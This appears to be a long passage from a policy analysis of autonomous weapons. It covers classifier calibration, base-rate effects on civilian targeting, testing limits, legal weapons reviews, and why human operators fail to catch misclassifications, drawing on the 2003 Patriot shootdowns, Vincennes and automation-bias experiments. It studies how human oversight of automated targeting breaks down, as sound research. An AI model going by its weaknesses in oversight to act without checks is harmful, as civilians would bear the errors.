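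The tractor's score of 0.91 means a 91% chance that it is a tank only if the network is calibrated, that is, if its scores match how often it is right. When a calibrated network gives labels a score of about 0.9, about nine in ten of them are correct.

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a network's predictions into bands by score, compare the average score in each band with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. A perfectly calibrated network has an error of 0. If a network always gives a score of 0.9 and is right half the time, its error is 0.4.

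In familiar conditions, the error is often small. Zhang and Su measured a version of it, before any correction, at 0.065 to 0.069 for their detector of people in thermal images. This figure depends on what counts as a correct detection. If the detector draws its box around a very small person two pixels too far to the side and one too high, the detection scores 0.30 on the usual overlap measure and counts as wrong, but it scores 0.87 on the measure they prefer and counts as right. Under both measures, a correct detection means only that a person is there.

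A network's accuracy and the reliability of its confidence scores can change a lot with image conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 image-processing networks at classifying whole scenes, for example by type of land use, in four sets of satellite and aerial pictures. On clear pictures, the networks were right about 84% of the time, with an average calibration error below 0.04. The researchers then added artificial cloud in five steps. Accuracy fell to 34% by the third step and 15% at the fifth, where the networks' calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Almost all of the networks were overconfident, meaning that their confidence scores stayed too high as accuracy fell.

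The heaviest cloud covered the whole picture, so a person could not have classified these scenes either, but would have said so. Lehmann and colleagues tested whether low confidence scores could serve as a warning by setting aside the least confident predictions. Under the heaviest cloud, this would have removed almost nothing, although 85% of the answers were wrong. Rescaling the scores with a factor fitted on clear pictures did not solve the problem, and neither did averaging five versions of the classifier. Another method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures. Blur was much less harmful than cloud, and the study did not test vehicles, so the exact figures do not carry over to a drone that targets tanks.

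*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside the conditions they were trained for, notes that their scores can be too low as well as too high, and that the direction of the error may differ from class to class. Correcting the scores usually takes labelled examples from the new conditions, which an army rarely has for an area it has just entered.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a test in which a detector was trained on one collection of street scenes and tried on another, and most of its errors were missed objects. Some misses protect civilians, because a drone that doesn't detect a tractor won't attack the farmer. But a miss endangers civilians when the drone has correctly identified a tank and fails to detect the family next to it. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that object detectors give no measure of uncertainty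 for areas where they report nothing, and that they are often overconfident that those areas are empty.

Shaya suggests a warning that does not depend on the score. The system usually has data on the angle from which it took an image, so it can check whether its collection shows each candidate vehicle from a similar angle. If not, it can refer the image to an analyst. An autonomous weapon has no analyst, but it could hold its fire. The check should catch many errors caused by an unusual angle. It would not help with a tractor that is missing from the collection, because the tractor would not be among the candidates.

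### Few targets among many civilians

A classifier can be very accurate and still produce a target list with a large share of civilians, because civilians far outnumber military targets. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and 20 are military. The system detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. It therefore flags 19 military vehicles and about 10 of the 980 civilian vehicles, so about a third of its targets are civilian.

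The civilian share of the targets is f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + dm], where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and m is the military share of all vehicles. The table applies the formula to the same classifier in four places.

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
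| 20 | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 68% |

A weapon advertised as correctly rejecting 99% of civilian vehicles may be a good weapon at a front line that civilians have left. On a main road behind the front, most of what it attacks may be civilian, even if the 99% figure is accurate there too.

The mix of vehicles also changes what a score means. Suppose the developers calibrated the network on a test set in which half the vehicles were military, and 95% of the vehicles that scored 0.95 were military. That is 19 military vehicles for every civilian one. On the road with 20 military vehicles in 1,000, civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, so there are now 19 military vehicles with that score for every 49 civilian ones. The chance that a vehicle with this score is military falls to about 28%, even if the images are as clear as in the test and the network works as before.

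Developers can correct for this if they know the true mix of military and civilian vehicles, but in a war that mix may change overnight. The exposure model for limits set before launch shows how many civilians a weapon may hit in total. Because of the base rate, a commander who receives a report of three destroyed tanks may also have good reason to think that one of them was something else, depending on which vehicles use the road.

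### What a test can show

Suppose a developer tests the drone on 300 civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes. If its true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, *n* trials without an error rule out rates above roughly 3/*n* at that confidence. The example above used a rate of 1%, so even after this perfect test, a third of the vehicles the drone identifies as targets could be civilian. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without an error, and up to 5% of the vehicles identified as targets on the same road could still be civilian.

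The calculation requires independent trials, and pictures from the same video are not independent. Alblas and colleagues had 289 pictures from three videos, but their model's accuracy varied so much between videos that the effective sample size for predicting its accuracy on a fourth is closer to three. The trials also have to include civilian objects such as tractors, because even a thousand tests on tanks would only show how often the drone finds tanks.

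The result also holds only for the conditions tested. Ten kinds of civilian vehicle, four kinds of weather and three viewing angles make 120 combinations, and 300 trials of each would total 36,000. Engineers can run fewer if they have reason to believe that a result in sunshine also holds in fog, but Shaya's change of scene suggests they shouldn't assume it. Alblas and colleagues describe the possible inputs to a vision system as essentially unlimited, so engineers can't test them all as they do with simple, rule-based machines.

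Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but what its designers leave out is a harder problem than the complexity of the weapon being tested. Shaya notes that simulated radar images also differ from measured ones. Stop Killer Robots told delegates that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that complex ones cannot be tested reliably in this way. But a network whose settings no longer change usually gives the same output for the same image, no matter how complex it is.

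Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2026 that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, according to AFP's report in Gulf News. Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose models, but a small drone is more likely to carry a much smaller network built for one task. That network may be more reliable at that task than a frontier system, or less, so his judgement does not settle whether such a drone can tell a tractor from a tank.

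### What weapons reviews and the Geneva duties catch

The Geneva drafts call for a legal review of new weapons, which Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol already requires of its parties from the study and development stage onwards. Article 36 prescribes no method, minimum number of tests or maximum error rate. The United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result.

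A review can stop a weapon with a known fault. If the drone labelled ten of 300 tractors as tanks in trials, the reviewing lawyers can reject it or approve it only for places without farming. If the trials included no tractors, the file will show no such error, and the lawyers will learn of the gap only if they ask what the testers left out. They could also ask for Shaya's check with the vehicles blacked out, which takes two extra training runs for each setting. But reviewing the weapon cannot replace checking the road where it will be used, because the same drone, with the same test results, can pick targets that are 1% civilian in one place and 68% civilian in another.

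Under the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS, significant modifications call for a new review. A busy development team may not regard lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 as a modification, since it changes only one number, but it could increase the number of tractors that score above the threshold several times over. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks, so that a new version replaces the old one before anyone has fully reviewed it.

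Stop Killer Robots wants to delete the word "significant" so that states cannot approve such changes without a review. A full legal review of every update would also delay the updates that correct errors, leaving civilians exposed to the old version for longer. An army could instead test every new version on a standard set of civilian vehicles and require a full legal review if the false-positive rate rises. It would need to add each vehicle that soldiers in the field report as misidentified, which they can do only if someone there finds out that, for example, a vehicle identified as a tank was a tractor.

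The duty to counter bias in data sets would catch some of the simplest omissions, such as a lack of civilian lorries, which anyone who lists the classes in a training set will notice. A link between tanks and mud is harder to find, because each picture and label is correct on its own. The duty also covers only "unintended" bias. If an army lowers the threshold for identifying a target because it would rather hit a few tractors than miss a tank, the added risk to farmers is deliberate, and the army would instead have to justify it under the rules on distinction and precautions.

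## What the operator can see of a wrong classification

If a drone labels a farmer's tractor "tank", its operator can save the farmer by refusing the strike, but only if he notices that this target differs from the real tank he let the drone attack earlier. According to research cited in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), an effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. An abort button provides only the means to intervene.

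### Why a veto needs independent information

The argument against supervision by label alone has three premises.

1. A supervisor makes the strikes that go ahead safer for civilians only if he stops a larger share of the wrong ones than of the right ones.
2. He can do that only with evidence that tends to differ between wrong strikes and right ones.
3. If his screen shows only the system's label, it shows him no such difference, because the tractor and the tank have the same label.

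This supervisor can therefore reduce the number of strikes but not the share of them that hit civilians. The second premise is standard in research on oversight. For example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is going wrong.

On the road where 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, the example classifier picks out 19 military vehicles and 9.8 civilian ones, so 34% of its targets are civilian. If an operator sees only the labels and refuses one target in ten at random, the drone attacks 17.1 military vehicles and 8.8 civilian ones, so 34% of the vehicles attacked are still civilian. His refusals spare about one civilian vehicle and about two military ones, but the army could get the same result by launching a tenth fewer drones.

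Now give him live video from a second drone. Suppose it exposes 70% of the errors, and he also refuses 5% of the right targets because they look doubtful. That leaves 18.05 military vehicles and 2.94 civilian ones, so the civilian share falls to about 14%. In general:

Wrong strikes per right strike after the veto = wrong strikes per right strike before it × (1 − w) / (1 − r)

Here w is the share of wrong targets the operator refuses, and r is the share of right targets the operator refuses. If w and r are equal, the veto changes only the total number of strikes, not the proportion aimed at wrong targets.

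The video helps less if it fails for the same reason as the classifier. Dust that hides a tractor's wheels from one camera may hide them from the other. The table assumes that the operator can catch none of the errors that the video shares with the classifier and 70% of the rest.

| What the operator has | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
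| No veto | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| Label only, refuses 10% at random | 17.1 | 8.8 | 34% |
| Video that fails independently | 18.05 | 2.9 | 14% |
| Video that shares half of the classifier's errors | 18.05 | 6.4 | 26% |
| Video that shares all of them | 18.05 | 9.8 | 35% |

In the last row the operator makes matters slightly worse, because he stops some strikes on real targets and none on civilians.

The drone's own video can expose errors in how the network interpreted an image, so independent information doesn't have to come from a different camera. If the network mistook the tractor for a tank because it had learned to associate mud with tanks, the picture may still be sharp enough for anyone to see a tractor. The video is much less useful when the image is poor, because a person can identify a grey smudge no better than the network can.

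The third premise also describes an extreme case, since few operators know nothing except the label. An operator who knows there is a dairy in the area has reason to doubt the label when three "tanks" appear beside it at milking time. That knowledge is independent information too, even though it isn't on his screen.

### What operators see in existing weapons

Civilians fare best when the error is plain in a video the operator can watch, as it was for the guard in Wood and Rebera's example. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is in a similar position while the link holds. An army could give the supervisor of an autonomous munition the same view if the munition sent back pictures early enough.

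A system can also mark a label as uncertain or list the alternatives. Public descriptions of weapons in service are rarely detailed enough to show whether operators get such a warning. Air-defence crews use a related signal, identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A missing answer may mean that the aircraft is hostile, or only that its transponder is broken.

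Air defence also provides the clearest cases of an operator who sees only a symbol. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) counts the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot missile system among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. Their radars track objects many kilometres away, often at night, so the crew usually has no image of the target. The crew may see a speed, a height and a course beside the symbol, but these come from the same radar track as the classification.

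If the weapon has no link to its operator, the operator cannot see a wrong classification. A Harpy munition searching for radars sends its users no picture to approve. Wood and Rebera describe the same problem for any weapon that has flown beyond its operator's range, because nobody can halt a mistaken attack once it has begun.

Many drones in Ukraine lose their link only near the target, where jamming is strongest and hills or buildings may block the signal as the drone descends. Manufacturers on both sides have therefore added software for the final approach. The pilot selects a vehicle on his video, and the software tracks it in the image and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. The pilot has seen and chosen the target, so this function alone probably doesn't make the drone an autonomous weapon under the Geneva characterisation. It also leaves less room for a hidden misclassification,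 because the pilot classified the target himself. But once the picture has gone, nobody can see whether the software has switched from tracking an army lorry to tracking a car overtaking it, or whether a child has run into the road.

Claims about drones that find their own targets are harder to check. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, names Ukraine's Saker Scout and Turkey's Kargu-2 among systems with some autonomous capabilities that armies may already be using. The company that makes the Saker Scout said in 2023 that its own drone had attacked without human approval on a small scale.

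The Kargu-2, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, became famous through a report that the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya published in March 2021. The panel wrote that in 2020, the Tripoli government's forces had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with drones and with autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. According to the panel, these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Many newspapers concluded that a machine had autonomously killed a person for the first time. The report did not identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed this way, or explain how the panel knew which mode the drones were in. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. The report is reasonable evidence that the drone was in Libya, but it does not establish that one selected a human target there.

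### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Official inquiries have documented two other cases much more fully. Both involve Patriot, an American air-defence system. Each Patriot battery has a radar and several missile launchers, which soldiers supervise from a control station. The soldiers must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless they stop it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of the system. During the invasion of Iraq, the batteries' task was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

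At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the British board of inquiry found. A Patriot battery tracked the aircraft, and the battery crew's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's transponder and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

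The system had not malfunctioned. Its designers had based the criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many types in use around the world, so the criteria were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them. One criterion was the lack of a transponder reply. A power failure had probably disabled the Tornado's transponder without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The operators therefore had two apparent signs of an attack, the missile symbol and the missing transponder reply, but the second did not independently confirm the first because the system had already used it to classify the aircraft.

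Better information existed outside the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. The crew also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted transponder query that all coalition aircraft used.

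The crew might even have saved the Tornado by waiting, because the board found that the system would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. A symbol-only display can therefore give the operator new evidence over time, which is an exception to the third premise. But the exception applies only when the operator can safely wait, and this crew believed that a missile was about to hit them.

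The board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the transponder fails and closer coordination between the people who plan airspace and those who use it. The commander who reviewed its work added a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The American inquiry concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

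After this shootdown, commanders tried to give themselves what Hawley calls a "second look". They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

The safeguard failed on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18 fighters were flying back to their carrier from the Karbala area. A Patriot battery mistook one for a ballistic missile and notified the command centre. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile. According to the US Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The summary does not state how long they had to decide. Two Patriot missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

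The second report was weak confirmation because both batteries used the same kind of radar. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, describes how Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of nonexistent missiles. The two reports could therefore have had the same cause, and nothing on the operators' screens would have shown this.

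According to the Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch. But according to Hawley, the officer in charge said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. If Hawley is right, the safeguard caused an order to prepare to result in a lethal launch that the officer had not intended.

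He adds that an Army board later recommended a reprimand because the officer could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight. Central Command announced that nobody would face disciplinary action.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that one of the transponder systems had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that a battery could be "very much alone" because air-defence systems did not share their data well. It recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, better shared information, and more operator involvement and control.

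By the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was roughly one mistaken shootdown per 20,000. Only nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports 11 engagements by American batteries, so the two mistakes were 18% of the total. As in the busy road example, this is a base-rate problem. Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a low error rate per sortie made a large share of the engagements mistaken.

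### From aircrew to civilians

All three victims were military aircrew on the same side as the batteries that killed them. The law on distinction protects civilians, not friendly forces, and an army already has a strong motive to avoid shooting down its own side's aircraft. But the same mechanism applies to civilians. The system classifies something it should spare as a target, and the operator's display repeats that classification. Civilians may be worse off in one respect, because a farmer's tractor has no transponder and no headquarters is expecting its return.

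Air defences have also killed large numbers of civilians. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of operators' role in air defence, examines the Patriot cases alongside the shooting down of three airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. Iranian investigators reported that an air defence battery had not realigned its radar after moving, so Flight 752, which was climbing away from Tehran, appeared to approach from another direction. Canada and Ukraine considered the Iranian report inadequate. If it is correct about the radar, the operator's display showed him a false course, and looking at it more carefully would not have helped.

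Flight 655 was different because the information was available. The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. *Machine Failing* reports that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, while the crew said it was descending. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during combat.

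Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the Aegis programme, pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s, without success. According to one reconstruction, the system had also reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft landing elsewhere and had not alerted the crew, so anyone who then asked for that track would have seen an aircraft losing height. Operators must be able to understand independent information in the time they have. On the *Vincennes*, about four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

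The problem has persisted with newer equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea for missiles and fired at both. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment, and found that the captain had low situational awareness.

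### Confidence scores and explanations

Showing the system's confidence is an easy remedy, but if the operator refuses every target with a low score, the software could do the same with a higher threshold. The operator adds something if he uses the score to choose which targets to check. Suppose he has time to check only 8 of the 28.8 targets on video, and video again exposes 70% of the errors among those he checks. If he picks the 8 at random, he will check 2.7 wrong targets on average and stop 1.9 of them. If the system marks 8 as doubtful and 5 of those are wrong, he will stop 3.5 on average.

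This works only if the system tends to give low confidence scores to its wrong classifications. The tractor that scores 0.91 would not be on the list, and in the cloud tests by Lehmann and colleagues, networks' confidence scores often stayed high as their accuracy collapsed.

Even when a model has low confidence, showing people its most likely answers may not help them catch its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers made people considerably more accurate on the questions it got right, but brought no meaningful gain on those it got wrong.

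The final Geneva elements no longer mention explainability, as Human Rights Watch reported, but a state could still build a weapon that explains its labels. It might show the operator a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the network, or a sentence such as "tracked vehicle with turret".

Explanations often make people more willing to follow a system, whether or not it is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's predictions significantly more often when a neutral explanation accompanied them than when there was none. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not judge its content. That would be dangerous for the farmer, because a false "tank" label may look better supported when it comes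 with a plausible reason.

The results also vary with the task. In one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), on a task called RAVEN, seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, while adding an explanation only made them more confident. In a comparison of different groups on the same task, the group shown probabilities most often recovered from the AI's errors and the group shown explanations did so least often, though the differences were not statistically significant. On another task, explanations did best on both counts. An army would therefore have to test a display on its own operators to learn whether it suits them.

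People seem to do better when they can look at the evidence for themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which people checked factual claims with an AI assistant, on cases where the assistant was unsure. The best display showed them only the evidence the assistant had gathered, with search results. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference too small to show that the display helped them catch the assistant's mistakes. Other forms of assistance encouraged people to over-rely on the AI.

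In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants spotted an AI's errors by comparing its explanation with the evidence. But they reported using the explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%), whereas an operator needs to use them more when the AI is wrong.

Showing operators pictures may help them more than highlighting what influenced the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) discusses earlier research in which people often classified images correctly although the explanatory heatmaps pointed to the wrong places, apparently because they could recognise the object themselves. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study in which highlighting the features that influenced the AI did not improve people's overall performance, while showing them similar examples did. A weapon could likewise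 display the training pictures closest to its target. If the operator could also see the target, he might well notice that a muddy tractor looked different from the muddy tanks in those pictures.

None of these experiments tested weapons, and most of their participants were probably under much less pressure than a Patriot crew with one minute to decide. Trained operators may do better than volunteers, but expertise does not always prevent these errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which even dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Automation bias can lead operators to disregard good evidence, but without such evidence even a sceptical operator can only refuse targets at random.

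### Second sensors and logs

A second sensor can supply the missing evidence if it has different weaknesses. Suppose it confirms 90% of the military targets on the road but only 10% of the civilian vehicles that the first sensor misclassified, and the weapon attacks only what both sensors classify as military. It would then attack 17.1 military vehicles and 0.98 civilian ones, and the civilian share would fall from 34% to about 5%. If the second sensor has the same weaknesses as the first and confirms 90% of the civilian vehicles too, the share stays at 34%, just as it did with the operator who refused targets at random. The two Patriot batteries were close to this case, and their agreement did further harm by reassuring people.

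Radar and a camera make a better pair than two radars because fog impairs a camera much more than a radar. Different kinds of sensors can still make the same errors. A radar detects a tractor as a large metal object and a heat sensor detects its hot engine, but both may classify it as a tank if engineers trained their classifiers without tractors. An army can find out how often two sensors fail together only by testing them on the same civilian objects.

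Investigators read a log after the strike, so it can protect only later farmers, and only if it contains the original image and somebody compares the label with what was there. If the log records only "tank, 0.91, destroyed", investigators cannot tell from it that the label was wrong. A munition without a link usually destroys its recording when it explodes. The British inquiry could reconstruct the Tornado's last flight because its members had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides.

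### Control without a view of each target

Supporters of control over effects, such as the ICRC, can reply that the operator doesn't need to see each classification if the limits set before launch keep the drone away from farms. The British board's findings partly support this. Criteria narrowed to the missiles Iraq actually had, or a return route that took account of the Patriot batteries, could have saved the Tornado without showing the Patriot crew any more information. When an incoming missile would arrive within seconds, such measures may be the only realistic protection.

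But then the protection depends on what people know before launch. They need a sound estimate of which civilians are in the area, an error rate that holds in the conditions there, and limits that the weapon will stay within. Hawley writes in his 2007 report that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified air tracks, but this information was not included in operators' training or procedures. Users still believed that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

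Wood and Rebera point out that users of an opaque system may be unable to restrict its deployment sensibly because they don't know what mistakes it could make, or why. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) describes users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of meaningful human control. If nobody can watch the weapon, users have to understand the errors it typically makes with civilian objects as well as its controls.

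To control effects, the commander therefore still needs independent information, but he needs it before and between attacks, when he has more time to gather it. Unless somebody examines the wrecks from the last search before he launches the next drone, he can't tell whether the error rate he relied on was right.

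## Whether the operator doubts the system and stops it in time

Suppose the drone searching for tanks sends its operator a sharp picture of a tractor, with the word "tank" beside it. Anyone who studies the picture can see the mistake. To save the farmer, the operator has to look at the picture, trust it over the label and abort the strike before the missile arrives. Psychologists have studied for decades why people often fail to catch and override a machine's mistakes, but they have mostly tested students, pilots and doctors, and very rarely soldiers.

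### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output although better evidence contradicts it, as when an operator lets the drone attack the tractor because the label reads "tank". In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, the drone might find a real tank but miss the family sheltering beside it, and the operator might not check the picture because no warning appeared.

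Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Half the students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the computer noticed only 59% of the problems it failed to report, while those without it noticed 97%. Students followed recommendations that the gauges contradicted about two times in three.

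These students were not pilots and nobody's life depended on them, so the percentages do not predict how soldiers will behave. The difference between the groups matters more, because both had the same gauges and the students without a computer read them almost perfectly. The gauges were good enough, but having a computer led people not to look at them.

### West Point cadets and the general public

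Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). In 2022 they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

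*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains many of its future officers. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who had also attended university and were no older than 25.

Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit, then saw ten more for 10 or 7 seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer, received a recommendation in most rounds, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human, whether it had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

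To measure automation bias, the researchers counted how often people gave up their own answer for a wrong one from the AI. They used only the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to determine the right answer. Across all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets made this mistake 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice results, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

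Both groups were much more likely to make the opposite mistake of keeping their own answer when the AI correctly contradicted it. Cadets did this in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Rejecting the AI's answer protects civilians when it wrongly labels them as enemies, but endangers them when it correctly labels them as civilians. Although the cadets were more resistant to bad advice than the public, they were about as likely to reject good advice.

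Cadets were also more willing to follow an adviser that had been extensively tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of those cases, compared with 4.6% when the adviser was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and trusting a tested system more is generally sensible. But passing a legal review gives a weapon a similar endorsement, even if it was never tested on civilian vehicles such as tractors.

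The time limits resemble those in air defence, but much else about the task differs from combat. The participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an operator usually sees the label together with the picture and has no earlier judgement to defend. The AI was wrong about as often as it was right, so participants had little chance to get used to a reliable system. They also had no other work to do, and the cadets received a little course credit just for finishing. The design could not measure errors of omission.

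The groups differed in more than military education, which weakens the comparison between them. In the unhurried practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. Adjusting for practice results did not remove the difference in bias, but the groups also differed in nationality, motivation and the year they took part. The study gives some reason to hope that military education helps but does not establish it, and it tested no serving officers.

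### Why a more reliable system can hide its errors

Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently very accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. They conclude that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. The comparison does not quite prove this, because the systems differed in how consistent their accuracy was, as well as how high.

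People keep checking an automated system if they see it fail now and then, so constant reliability can make them less watchful. In an early experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people steer, manage fuel and supervise an automated engine monitor at the same time. People caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between more and less reliable periods.

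People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for tools in cluttered pictures similar to luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People spend less time searching a picture after seeing many without a tool.

Armies still have reason to prefer accurate weapons, because a large fall in errors can outweigh the larger share that operators miss. If 500 of 1,000 targets were wrong and operators missed 7% of the errors, 35 wrong strikes would go ahead. If 10 were wrong and they missed 30%, only 3 would. But that is about four times what an army would predict if it assumed that operators still missed 7%. A smaller improvement in accuracy could prevent no wrong strikes at all, because halving a system's errors makes no difference if operators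 miss twice the share of them. An army therefore cannot assume that operators will catch the same share of errors in a war where errors are rare as they did in an exercise full of them.

### Seconds, workload and long watches

Some operators run out of time before they can check a target. For example, a supervisor might be watching several loitering munitions, each of which strikes 30 seconds after classifying a target unless he aborts. The abort command stops working 5 seconds before impact, so he has 25 seconds to receive the picture, examine it, decide and send the command. These steps take 20 seconds, which leaves him 5 seconds to spare with one munition.

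Now let each munition find a target every four minutes on average, at unpredictable times. If a second munition classifies something during the first 15 seconds of his check, he will finish the first target too late to deal with the second. With two munitions in the air, this happens during about 6% of his checks. With eight, it happens during about 35%. He has not relaxed or become too trusting, and his training makes no difference. (The times are invented, but the problem is the same with any others in which a check takes up most of the time available.)

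If an overloaded operator doesn't examine a target, a munition that strikes unless someone aborts may kill civilians, while one that waits for approval may miss a chance to hit a tank. Requiring approval puts a human in the loop, so the munition would no longer be an autonomous weapon under the Geneva characterisation. The Geneva texts do not limit how many weapons one person may supervise, although a limit would be easy to write and check.

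Armies have a strong incentive to give each operator more targets. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System targeting platform, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the workload was the same, each person was responsible for a hundred times as many targets.

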